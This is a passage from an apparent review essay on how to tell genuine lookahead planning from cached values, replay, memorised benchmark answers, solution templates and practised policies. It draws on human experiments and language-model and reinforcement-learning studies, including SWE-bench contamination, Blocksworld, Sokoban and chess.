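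The distance to the change also matters. An agent that looks only one step ahead and then uses a cached value would pass both tests on these short chains, because it has learned up-to-date values for A2 and B2. It would fail if the chains were longer and the change came nearer the end. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) tested a simulated learner with this kind of one-step lookahead in a maze. After the learner had explored the maze, the researchers repeatedly placed it at a location with a new reward. Back at the start, many steps away, it had no basis for choosing a direction. An agent with successor predictions took the shortest path at once, but when a barrier later blocked its usual route, it headed for the barrier.

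Successor predictions also depend on the agent's own habits. Suppose A2 also leads to a state, A4, that has never given a reward, so the agent has stopped going there. Its stored prediction for visits to A4 is close to zero. If the experimenter then puts the agent in A4 and lets it find a reward of 50, the agent multiplies 50 by that near-zero prediction and still undervalues A1. Russek and colleagues proposed using such a change as a further test, now known as policy revaluation. A full planner passes it because it considers what it could do at A2 as well as what it usually does there.

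### How people respond to the two changes

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment in which Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people on chains much like the ones above. Participants saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. Later they saw only the second half of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped, and then said which of the two starting pictures they preferred. They scored well above chance after either change, though far from perfectly, and slightly better when the rewards had been swapped.

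People's success after the transition change shows that they did not rely only on cached values or only on stored successor predictions. They did slightly better after reward changes, which is harder to explain with a plain mixture of planning and cached values, because a planner should handle both changes and cached values should handle neither. Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine planning with successor predictions. Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the human results with a different mechanism, a neural network that stores individual experiences and retrieves those that resemble the current situation. Successor predictions are therefore one possible explanation of the difference, but not the only one.

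A newer, larger online experiment with 520 people found a much bigger gap (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*). The clearest evidence on ordinary choice comes from 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash. They first learned which of four paths through ten states paid the most. They then made nine trips starting partway along the paths, during which they could discover a change. Finally, they made five choices from the start without feedback.

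Participants adapted well when the rewards changed, but when the transitions changed, they were not significantly more likely to abandon their old path than in a control condition where they had no reason to (odds ratio 1.3, p = 0.86). The odds ratios for reward changes were around 900 or higher. The contrast is clear, although ratios that large depend heavily on how the statistical model treats differences between people.

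On its own, this looks like strong evidence for stored successor predictions, but the participants did just as well at policy revaluation, where ordinary successor predictions should fail. In that test, a large reward appeared in a place they had almost never visited. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may have formed their predictions at the beginning, when the task made them try every path once, and then stopped updating them. Such predictions would give some weight to every location, including those that people later avoided.

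A planner that learns quickly about rewards and slowly about transitions would also produce this pattern. Musial and colleagues lean toward the successor explanation, partly because it fitted the choices somewhat better, but say they can't distinguish the two with their data. They also point out that people responded faster after transition changes (about 529 milliseconds) than after reward changes (about 576), although a planner should have needed time to work through the steps. This is weak evidence, since someone who hadn't noticed the change in transitions would also answer quickly.

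It isn't clear why people coped with transition changes in the 2017 experiment but not in this one. The newer task had longer paths, and the change came further from the start. If people look only a step or two ahead, these differences could explain the result, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Replay between trials

Even an agent that passes transition revaluation may not be looking ahead when it chooses. It could have updated its stored values earlier, by going over old experiences while idle. The computer scientist Richard Sutton built this idea into a learning system called Dyna. Between real steps, Dyna learns from remembered or simulated steps as if they had just occurred.

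A few replays can be enough, as the two chains show. Suppose the second steps have changed, and the agent has learned from starting in A2 and B2 that these states are now worth 1 and 10. Its cached values for A1 and B1 are still 10 and 1. During a rest, it replays the old step from A1 to A2 twice. Each replay moves the value of A1 halfway toward that of A2, first from 10 to 5.5 and then to 3.25. Two replays of the step from B1 to B2 raise the value of B1 from 1 to 5.5 and then to 7.75. When the agent returns to the start, it only has to compare the two stored values, 3.25 and 7.75, to correctly choose B1.

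In simulations by Russek and colleagues, an agent of this kind could adapt to a new reward, a blocked path and a better reward off its usual route if it had enough time for replay. Without enough replay, it failed all three tests. An agent that combined replay with successor predictions also passed all three with enough replay, and could still adapt to the new reward without enough replay.

Researchers have recorded replay in rats, whose brain cells fired during rest and sleep in the same order as when the rats ran through a maze. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) looked for a link between replay and later choices in 24 people (*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*). The participants played a thief who had to learn which way to go in a building to steal the most money. They then revisited only the later rooms, where the amounts had changed in half of the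 blocks, and had three 30-second rests along the way. The first room had a picture of a face and the later rooms had pictures of scenes, or the reverse, so the researchers could use brain scans to estimate how strongly people reactivated the first room's category while they rested.

When the amounts had changed, people with more of this activity were more likely to switch to the better first choice afterward (a correlation of 0.54). In blocks where the amounts hadn't changed, the correlation was not significant (−0.13), and the two correlations differed significantly. Activity related to the later rooms did not predict switching.

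This fits the replay explanation, but the sample was small and the study didn't manipulate replay. The scans also showed only that people were reactivating faces or scenes, not why. Some participants may have spent the rest periods deliberately thinking about which way to go next time. That would be lookahead done early, and it would probably produce much the same signal as automatic replay. The task also changed only rewards, so the results don't directly show how people adapt to new transitions.

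Whether replay counts as a lean explanation depends partly on what the agent replays. If it repeats stored experiences in random order, it is only doing more of the learning it would do anyway. But an agent that uses a model to generate new sequences and compares where they lead is doing most of what people mean by planning, only at a different time. Both kinds of replay can produce the same stored values, so the agent's final choice doesn't show which kind it used.

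Experimenters can at least test whether the computation happens during rest or at the moment of choice. Russek and colleagues suggest shortening the rest periods or filling them with a distracting task, which should impair the performance of a subject that depends on replay. Time pressure at the moment of choice should impair a subject more if it searches through the options then. Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) point out in *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* that people and animals also replay sequences while they are working on a task, so the results may not be clear-cut. Success on spoon tests with long delays is especially open to explanation by replay. An overnight wait is meant to make the test more demanding, but it also gives the animal many hours to replay what it has learned.

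## Memorized test items and solution procedures in language models

A language model can pass a planning test by recalling either the answer to that particular test item or a procedure that solves every problem of the same type. Similarly, a person can multiply 17 by 24 by remembering that the answer is 408 or by remembering how to do long multiplication, but only long multiplication will still work if the numbers change.

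Researchers can guard against memorized items by writing new problems. But a model can still solve new problems with a solution template, which is a memorized procedure that solves every instance of a problem type without search. To detect a template, researchers have to examine how the model reaches its answer or change the task so that the template no longer works.

### Detecting memorized items

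Contamination is the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so outside researchers usually have to infer contamination from what the model does. They have three main methods, and each can give a false alarm:

| Method | Sign of memorization | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the problem | The score falls | The new wording is harder or less clear |
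| Hiding part of the text | The model supplies the missing words | The missing words are easy to guess |
| Comparing problems from before and after the end of training | The score is lower on the later ones | The later problems are harder |

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) applied the first two methods to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Six models, most of them from 2024, averaged 61.5% on 100 original questions and 56.4% on paraphrased versions. On a larger set of 513 questions with part of the text hidden, an average of 72.5% showed signs of memorization. That figure is probably too high, because one correctly guessed word was enough to flag a question, and a missing word can often be guessed from the rest of the sentence. The models reproduced a hidden wrong answer word for word only 14.2% of the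 time, but this is better evidence of memorization because a wrong answer is much harder to guess.

*Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) compared results across training cutoffs and found evidence that models often answered questions about software projects by recalling posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. Some answers were almost identical to the original posts.

### Recalled bug fixes

SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, consists of real bug reports from open-source software. The agent gets a report and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. This normally takes many steps, but a model that has memorized the fix can skip most of them. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 projects, and the original fixes are all public.

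Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the bug report and the name of the project and asked which file needed to change. The models couldn't see any of the code. OpenAI's o3 did best:

| Source of the problems | Correct file named by o3 | Same, leaving out reports that mention file paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
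| Mostly newer problems from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

(The study's abstract gives 53% as the highest score on other projects, but the chart has scores of up to 56%.)

A programmer who knows a project well can often guess where a bug is, so a correct guess doesn't prove that the model has seen the problem before. The newer problems come from the same projects, so they help separate knowledge of a project from memory of a particular problem. For o3, most of the drop occurred between the Verified problems and these newer ones, as expected if it remembered particular problems. The drop may also have occurred because the newer bugs were harder to locate from a description.

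Liang and colleagues also gave eight models the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified problems. But some fixes are short and predictable, and without the same test on newer problems, it is hard to know how many of these matches came from memory.

OpenAI, which had created the Verified set, later found more direct evidence. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 question three newer models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

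In another case, memory seems to have helped GPT-5.2 solve a coding task. The hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem statement didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Lookahead would not have produced that name. The model may have learned it from the software's release notes rather than from a copy of the test, so searching the training data for test questions might not have revealed the problem.

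OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of contamination and partly because many of the hardest problems had faulty tests. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

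### Disguising familiar code

Showing that a model can recall some fixes doesn't establish how much of its score depends on recall. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure this by disguising the SWE-bench Verified projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, classes and functions (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, for example), changed the order of the code, and rewrote the parts near each bug. The programs still behaved the same and had the same bugs.

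The full disguise lowered the success rates of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. In the three models that were also tested on each change separately, new names caused most of the drop, while rewording the bug report lowered success rates by at most 2 points. A test that only rewords problems can therefore miss much of a model's dependence on familiar material.

The disguise might also make the code harder for anyone to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems newer than the model. It solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memorization explanation, but the sample is small. The disguise had cut the model's success on the Verified problems by about a quarter, and a similar loss here would have been only four or five problems.

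The models kept most of their success on the disguised code. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's success rate fell only from 72.8% to 66.8%, although it took more than twice as many actions. In one example, an agent fixed a bug in 37 actions in the original code and needed 217 to reach the same fix in the disguised version. Familiar names had apparently helped the agent find the right part of the code quickly, and without them it had to search.

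### A procedure for every Blocksworld problem

In most planning tests for language models, researchers can easily generate new problems, so memorized procedures are a greater concern than memorized items. The clearest example is Blocksworld, a puzzle that AI researchers have used for decades. The aim is to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table into other stacks. Only a block with nothing on top of it can be moved, either to the table or onto another uncovered block.

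A simple template solves every solvable problem of this kind:

1. Move every block to the table, working down from the top of each stack.
2. Build the required stacks from the bottom up.

Gupta and Nau (1992) point out in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that this procedure takes at most two moves per block. The model has to read the goal and keep track of where the blocks are, but it never has to compare possible sequences of moves.

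Suppose A is on B, and B and C are on the table. The goal is to keep A on B and add C on top of A. The template gives this plan:

1. Move A to the table.
2. Move A back onto B.
3. Move C onto A.

The shortest plan is just to move C onto A. But most tests of language models accept any valid plan, so both plans pass. A model that follows the template correctly will pass every Blocksworld test of this type without lookahead.

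Following the template can still be hard. With 477 blocks it could take up to 954 moves, and a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete a plan of that length less than 40% of the time. A long valid plan is therefore good evidence that a model can keep track of a changing situation, but much weaker evidence that it looked ahead.

### Procedures that nearly match the shortest plan

Researchers could try to detect the template by looking for wasted moves, such as taking A off B and putting it back. But a slightly better procedure avoids most of that waste. Gupta and Nau describe one that works roughly like this:

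- If a block can go straight to its final position, move it there.
- If no block can, move a misplaced block to the table, starting with any that don't belong on another block.

A block counts as in its final position only if everything beneath it is also correct. In the example, A is already in position and C can go straight onto it, so the procedure finds the one-move plan. It uses the current arrangement and the goal to choose each move, without working out what will happen several moves later.

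This procedure never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves, and it wastes moves only when the problem contains what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, but the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Neither A nor D can go straight to its goal position because the other is in the way, so one of them has to go to the table first. In this case it doesn't matter which. When several deadlocks overlap, moving one block may resolve more than one of them, so the choice of block affects the length of the plan. Gupta and Nau proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

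In practice, simple procedures do better than this worst case. Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, tested several on large problems, and the plans were, on average, well under twice the shortest length. The programs could plan for ten thousand blocks in a second.

Counting moves can therefore reveal the crude template but not necessarily the better one, which always finds the shortest plan on problems without deadlocks. To distinguish the better template from search, researchers would have to require the shortest possible plan and use problems with overlapping deadlocks.

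### Mystery Blocksworld

Another way to test for memorization is obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a problem with random strings or unrelated words but leaves its structure unchanged. "Stack" and "table" might become meaningless codes, for example, but the same actions would still be possible. Conventional planning programs use only the structure, so obfuscation does not affect them.

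The best-known example for language models is Mystery Blocksworld. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that use vague or deliberately misleading words. Early language models solved almost none of these problems, and some solved none at all. This was good evidence that their success on ordinary Blocksworld had depended on familiar words.

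The models' failure on problems with misleading names was weaker evidence that they couldn't plan. Such names can confuse a planner that has to work out what each action does, and these models found even the ordinary problems difficult. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, solved 49.8% of a standard set with three to five blocks. When Bohnet and colleagues had it check each step of its plan against the rules and revise any mistakes, it solved 89.3%. Many of the original failures may therefore have been correctable mistakes in applying the rules.

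### Frontier models on new problems

The results from Mystery Blocksworld are now mostly of historical interest. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with newer models, used much harder problems from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Its Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans were more than 1,000 actions long, whereas the standard set for language models had at most five blocks and needed no more than 16 actions.

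Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems for each domain, 360 in total. Each prompt contained a formal description of the problem and worked examples from two other domains. The models had one attempt at each problem and couldn't run code or use other tools. A separate program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings and repeated the test.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
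|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA, a conventional planner | 204 | 204 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track at the 2023 competition, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is impressive. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core for up to 30 minutes per problem, while the language models used far more computing power.

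Memorized answers are a very unlikely explanation for these results. The problems were new, and a stored plan for one arrangement of hundreds of blocks would be useless for another. Familiar names can't explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success either, since it solved almost as many problems when the names were random. Familiar names made more difference for GPT-5, which solved about a quarter fewer problems without them.

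Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. It may have needed the extra reasoning either to work out what the names stood for or to search for a solution, but the amount of reasoning alone doesn't show which.

### Recognizing a disguised problem

A model can recognize a problem by its structure even when the names in it are random. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. After recognizing a domain, the model could in principle use any procedure it had memorized for that domain.

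If recognition explained the model's success, it should have coped better with the disguise in those four domains than in the others. The results don't show this:

| Domain | Recognized | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | −3 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 | −7 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 | −4 |
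| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 | −1 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 | −1 |

The model solved 7 fewer problems in both the recognized domains (down from 104 to 97) and the unrecognized ones (down from 141 to 134). Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability isn't just a matter of recalling familiar domains.

That conclusion seems right, but the comparison is rough. The model solved four more Transport problems with random names than with ordinary ones, which suggests that differences of a few problems can easily arise by chance. Recognition might also have kept scores from falling further in some disguised domains. And a model can use a familiar pattern that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

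### Why repetitive problems still allow templates

Even a model that doesn't recognize a domain may be able to solve its problems without search if repeating the same few actions works. In Spanner, an agent has to collect spanners from several places and use them to tighten nuts at a gate. A model could pick up every spanner on the way and then tighten the nuts one by one. In Childsnack, it could make and serve a sandwich for each child in turn, as long as it set aside the right ingredients for children with allergies.

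Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in these two domains, solving 45 and 44 of 45 problems with ordinary names. LAMA, a conventional planner that uses search, solved only 15 and 18. A model that has found the right routine can easily solve problems that are hard for a search program, so beating a conventional planner is not in itself evidence that the model searches.

There is direct evidence of a template in Blocksworld. The Gemini models' reasoning showed that they often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, even when parts of the existing stacks could have stayed in place. The models may still have been capable of search, but there was little need for it because any valid plan counted as a success.

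Success on Sokoban is better evidence that a model isn't just following a template. The agent can push boxes but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and a good player has to think about where each push will lead. There is no simple routine like the one for Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 problems, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu, and still solved 14 when the names were random. But the problems ranged from 1 box to 78, and some of those it solved may have been small enough to need little lookahead.

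Where a routine comes from also matters. If the model learned the Spanner routine from similar problems in training, it is using a memorized template. If it read the rules of an unfamiliar domain and worked out a routine that would always succeed, it probably had to consider what the actions would lead to, which is much closer to planning. The finished plan would be the same either way. Testing with new problems and random names rules out memorized answers and dependence on familiar words, but it can't show whether the model remembered the routine or just worked it out. It also can't rule out a policy that the model learned by practicing on large numbers of generated puzzles.

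### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi and river crossings

Templates were also central to a widely discussed dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave increasingly large versions of several puzzles to models that reason at length before answering. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

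One of the puzzles was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A textbook procedure solves it for any number of disks. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

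Critics objected that the models had to write out every move, so the test measured their ability to produce long answers as much as their reasoning. In a reply, Alex Lawsen reported that models could write a short program that printed the correct moves for 15 disks. Another of the puzzles was to get several pairs of people across a river without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. Lawsen noticed that this is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the models had lost credit for not finding a solution.

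The criticism of the impossible puzzles is decisive, but the argument about long answers is weaker. A ten-disk solution would take about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, well within the limit of around 64,000, yet the models were already failing at that size. Giving them the procedure in the prompt barely helped. This suggests they had trouble carrying out a long series of steps correctly.

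The Tower of Hanoi results cited by both sides are weak evidence about lookahead. A model can solve the puzzle by following the textbook procedure, and it can write a program that solves it by recalling one of many published versions. A model that fails after hundreds of moves may have lost track of the disks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed on a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of the river crossing in training. The river crossing may also be harder to reason about, because passengers sometimes have to go back to the side they came from.

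### The 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle is harder to solve with a simple routine than Blocksworld. It has eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a three-by-three grid, and the player slides tiles into the space until they are in order. Moving one tile into place often moves another out of place, whereas a finished part of a Blocksworld stack can stay where it is.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 random 8-puzzles to solve without running code. The 8-puzzle has 181,440 solvable starting positions, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt included examples of a simple search method. Its total rose to 68% when the researchers gave it up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid position, and told it what had gone wrong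 and how many moves the shortest solution needed. Its successful solutions under these conditions averaged about 49 moves, while the shortest possible solutions averaged 21.

Many failures came from illegal moves, which suggests the models had lost track of the board. To separate this problem from poor planning, Schepanowski and Ling asked for one move at a time and listed the legal moves at each step. No model solved any puzzle this way. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial.

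This result is evidence that the models couldn't reliably find the shortest solution, since a planner that could would have succeeded even in the new format. It doesn't show that the models never looked ahead, because the new format created another difficulty. The models saw only the current board, the legal moves and their previous move, so they couldn't check whether they had been in a position before. A model that planned a good route on one turn would have had to work it out again on the next, and if it chose a different route, it could easily have ended up going in circles.

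People can also solve sliding puzzles with a fixed method, such as completing the top row first, so solving them would not have proved that the models looked ahead either. The study tested models from 2025, so its failure rates are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### Adding a constraint

Researchers can also make a familiar template fail by adding a condition to the problem. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) did this with Blocksworld and a game about finding a coin in a house. They wrote 100 one-sentence constraints for each domain and paired every constraint with a suitable problem.

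In one example, a red block is on a blue block, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to put the blue block on the red one. The usual solution is to move the red block to the table and then put the blue block on top of it. An added rule requires the solver to move the yellow block immediately after the red one, so the solver has to pick up the yellow block and put it down again before moving the blue one. A model that automatically follows the usual template will break this rule.

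Adding a constraint roughly halved performance across four models that reason before answering. Performance dropped both when the models wrote plans themselves and when they translated the problem into a formal language for a conventional solver.

Reliance on templates would explain such a drop, but so would the difficulty of understanding and following an extra rule. The second explanation has some support, because performance also fell when a conventional solver did the planning and the model only had to describe the problem correctly.

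The type of constraint could help distinguish these explanations. Some constraints make a problem easier. For example, one starts with all three blocks already on the table, which cuts the plan from four actions to two. If a model still writes the old four-action plan, it is probably repeating a familiar solution. A mistake on a constraint that makes the plan longer is harder to interpret, because a model that does look ahead could also fail to find the longer plan.

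## Policies learned by practice in similar environments

In procedural generation, a program creates new game levels or problems by following fixed rules and filling in the details at random. Researchers use it to make sure that a test contains nothing the AI system has already seen. But if the same program generated the training levels, each test level is a new instance of a familiar environment. The system can then succeed with a policy it learned in training, much as a driver who has parked between thousands of pairs of cars can park between two new ones without much thought.

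This explanation doesn't require memorized answers or a memorized procedure of the kind that solves Blocksworld. It also leaves open how the practiced policy chooses an action.

### The generalization gap

The generalization gap is the difference between an agent's score on its training levels and its score on new levels from the same generator. A large gap means much of what the agent learned applies only to the training levels.

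In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the gap between agents' performance on training levels and on new ones. They used CoinRun, a simple video game they designed, in which a character must travel from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end without hitting an obstacle. The agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The gap was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000. The agents that did best on new levels had trained on a different level in every game, about two million in all.

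A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order, and became competent at the first several levels of most games. Cobbe and colleagues call this "an illusion of meaningful progress", because tests with the levels in a random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

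These numbers are mostly of historical interest because they come from small networks trained from scratch, but the reasoning still applies. Equal scores on training and new levels rule out memorized levels, but they don't show how the agent chooses its actions. The coin in CoinRun is always at the right end, so an agent could do well on new levels by running right and jumping over whatever is in the way. An agent that predicted where each jump would land could do equally well, so a high score doesn't favor either explanation.

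### Language-model agents trained near their benchmarks

Researchers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, such as shopping on a simulated website. The same environments often serve as benchmarks, with some tasks set aside for testing, so a high score may reflect practice in that environment more than a general ability to plan.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how well such practice transfers to other environments. They trained two small models in one environment at a time and tested them in five. The table shows the change in the larger model's score, in percentage points.

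| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in environments where it had practiced and about 3 in others. But practice carried over to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the model's success on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

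How well a policy transferred depended partly on what the environments had in common. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, probably because both require good search queries. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list.

Losses were more common in a similar study by Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. One of their starting models had already been trained on examples from three of the four test environments. Further training in any one of the four lowered its success rate in each of the other three. For example, training on ALFWorld raised the model's success rate there by 60.6 percentage points but lowered it from 18.0% to 10.0% in SciWorld, which has similar tasks set in a laboratory. Adding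 irrelevant details to the training descriptions, such as the color of a wall, could reduce the losses. This suggests that the models had been relying on patterns specific to one environment.

A new type of task in a familiar environment is an intermediate case. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained a model on four types of ALFWorld task and tested it on two others. The trained model solved 58.1% of tasks of one new type and 36.0% of the other, compared with 42.8% and 21.2% for a model that relied on prompting alone. Practice thus helped with the new types too, though less than with most of the practiced ones.

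Some evidence suggests that knowledge of actions' effects transfers to new environments better than a practiced policy does. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reports that a small model trained on part of ALFWorld solved 66.7% of tasks in unseen ALFWorld settings but only 5.7% in WebShop. When the model also learned to predict how the environment would respond to each action, these figures rose to 76.3% and 10.8%. In a separate comparison, training on scrambled or random responses gave little or no benefit, so the accuracy of the predictions seems to have mattered. But the extra training could have improved the model's policy without the model using any predictions when it acted.

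*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how environments respond, but not to choose actions. Training on computer terminals raised its score on terminals by 14.2 points and its scores in three other kinds of environment by 5.0 to 11.8 points. This is much better transfer than Xi and colleagues found for policies, although the two studies measured different things and started from different models.

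All of these models are small, and most were trained in a single environment. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in all five environments, it did well in all five, but none of them was then unfamiliar to it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the largest models transfer. They do show that a high score on new tasks can come from a policy that works much less well in a different environment.

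### Strong chess without explicit search

It is harder to tell whether a policy learned by practice looks ahead. Chess is a useful case because conventional chess programs search ahead.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to get strong chess play without search during play. They took the positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, about 15 billion estimates in all. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the network scores every legal move and picks the best one, which is the model-free rule of taking the action with the largest Q(s, a).

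The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorized positions can't explain the result.

The network had three main weaknesses:

- It saw only the current position, so it couldn't tell when a repeated position was about to make the game a draw.
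- It could be indecisive when it was winning easily. In one game, a smaller version of the network passed over a checkmate in three moves for one in five. On the next turn it might have switched to yet another winning line, and such delays sometimes cost the network the win.
- It made occasional tactical mistakes, which may be one reason its rating against other programs was only 2299.

Ruoss and colleagues added workarounds for the first two problems. If the network predicted a chance of winning above 99% for each of its top five moves, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Stockfish chose among them. So the player had a little help from search in positions it had almost won.

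One would expect this indecisiveness from a player that follows stored values without a plan, but a player that looked ahead and considered all wins equally good could also wander, especially if it forgot its plan after every move, as this network had to. The training data did treat wins as equal, recording every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty.

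The result shows that a player can reach grandmaster level against people with almost no search written into its program. Stockfish did the searching earlier, when it produced the training data. The result doesn't establish whether the network itself looks ahead. A network can sometimes recognize a distant outcome from the pattern on the board. For example, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that found the only drawing move in a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. The paper presents this as detecting the fortress, but a correct move alone can't show whether the network recognized the pattern or examined the continuations.

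### A Sokoban agent that uses extra time

The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban has provided much better evidence. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a model-free agent on levels with four boxes. The agent was given no model of the game and no search program, only rewards for progress and a recurrent network that could process the same picture several times before each move. After training on 900,000 levels, it solved 99% of new ones.

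The agent also generalized well when trained on fewer levels. With 10,000 training levels, its generalization gap was 6.5 points, compared with 33.5 for a smaller version of the network. When the number of boxes increased from four to seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5 points.

Guez and colleagues reasoned that a planner should also do better with more time to compute. They made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while its network kept processing the picture. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the extra steps.

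A table of stored values gives the same answer however long the agent waits, so improvement with extra time rules out the simplest kind of practiced policy. It is weaker evidence of lookahead, because a slow network might need the time just to finish recognizing the position. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a more specific effect in an agent of the same kind that the researchers trained. In levels where placing the first box too soon could block the rest, the agent tended to push that box onto a target about four steps early. Extra time prevented the mistake. This makes lookahead more plausible, but researchers had to examine the network itself to find out what the agent was doing with the time.

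### Reading a future move from the network

A network's activity at any moment is a list of numbers. A linear probe is a program that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each possible answer. Researchers adjust the weights until the correct answer usually gets the highest score. If the probe then works on new examples, the activity contains information about the answer.

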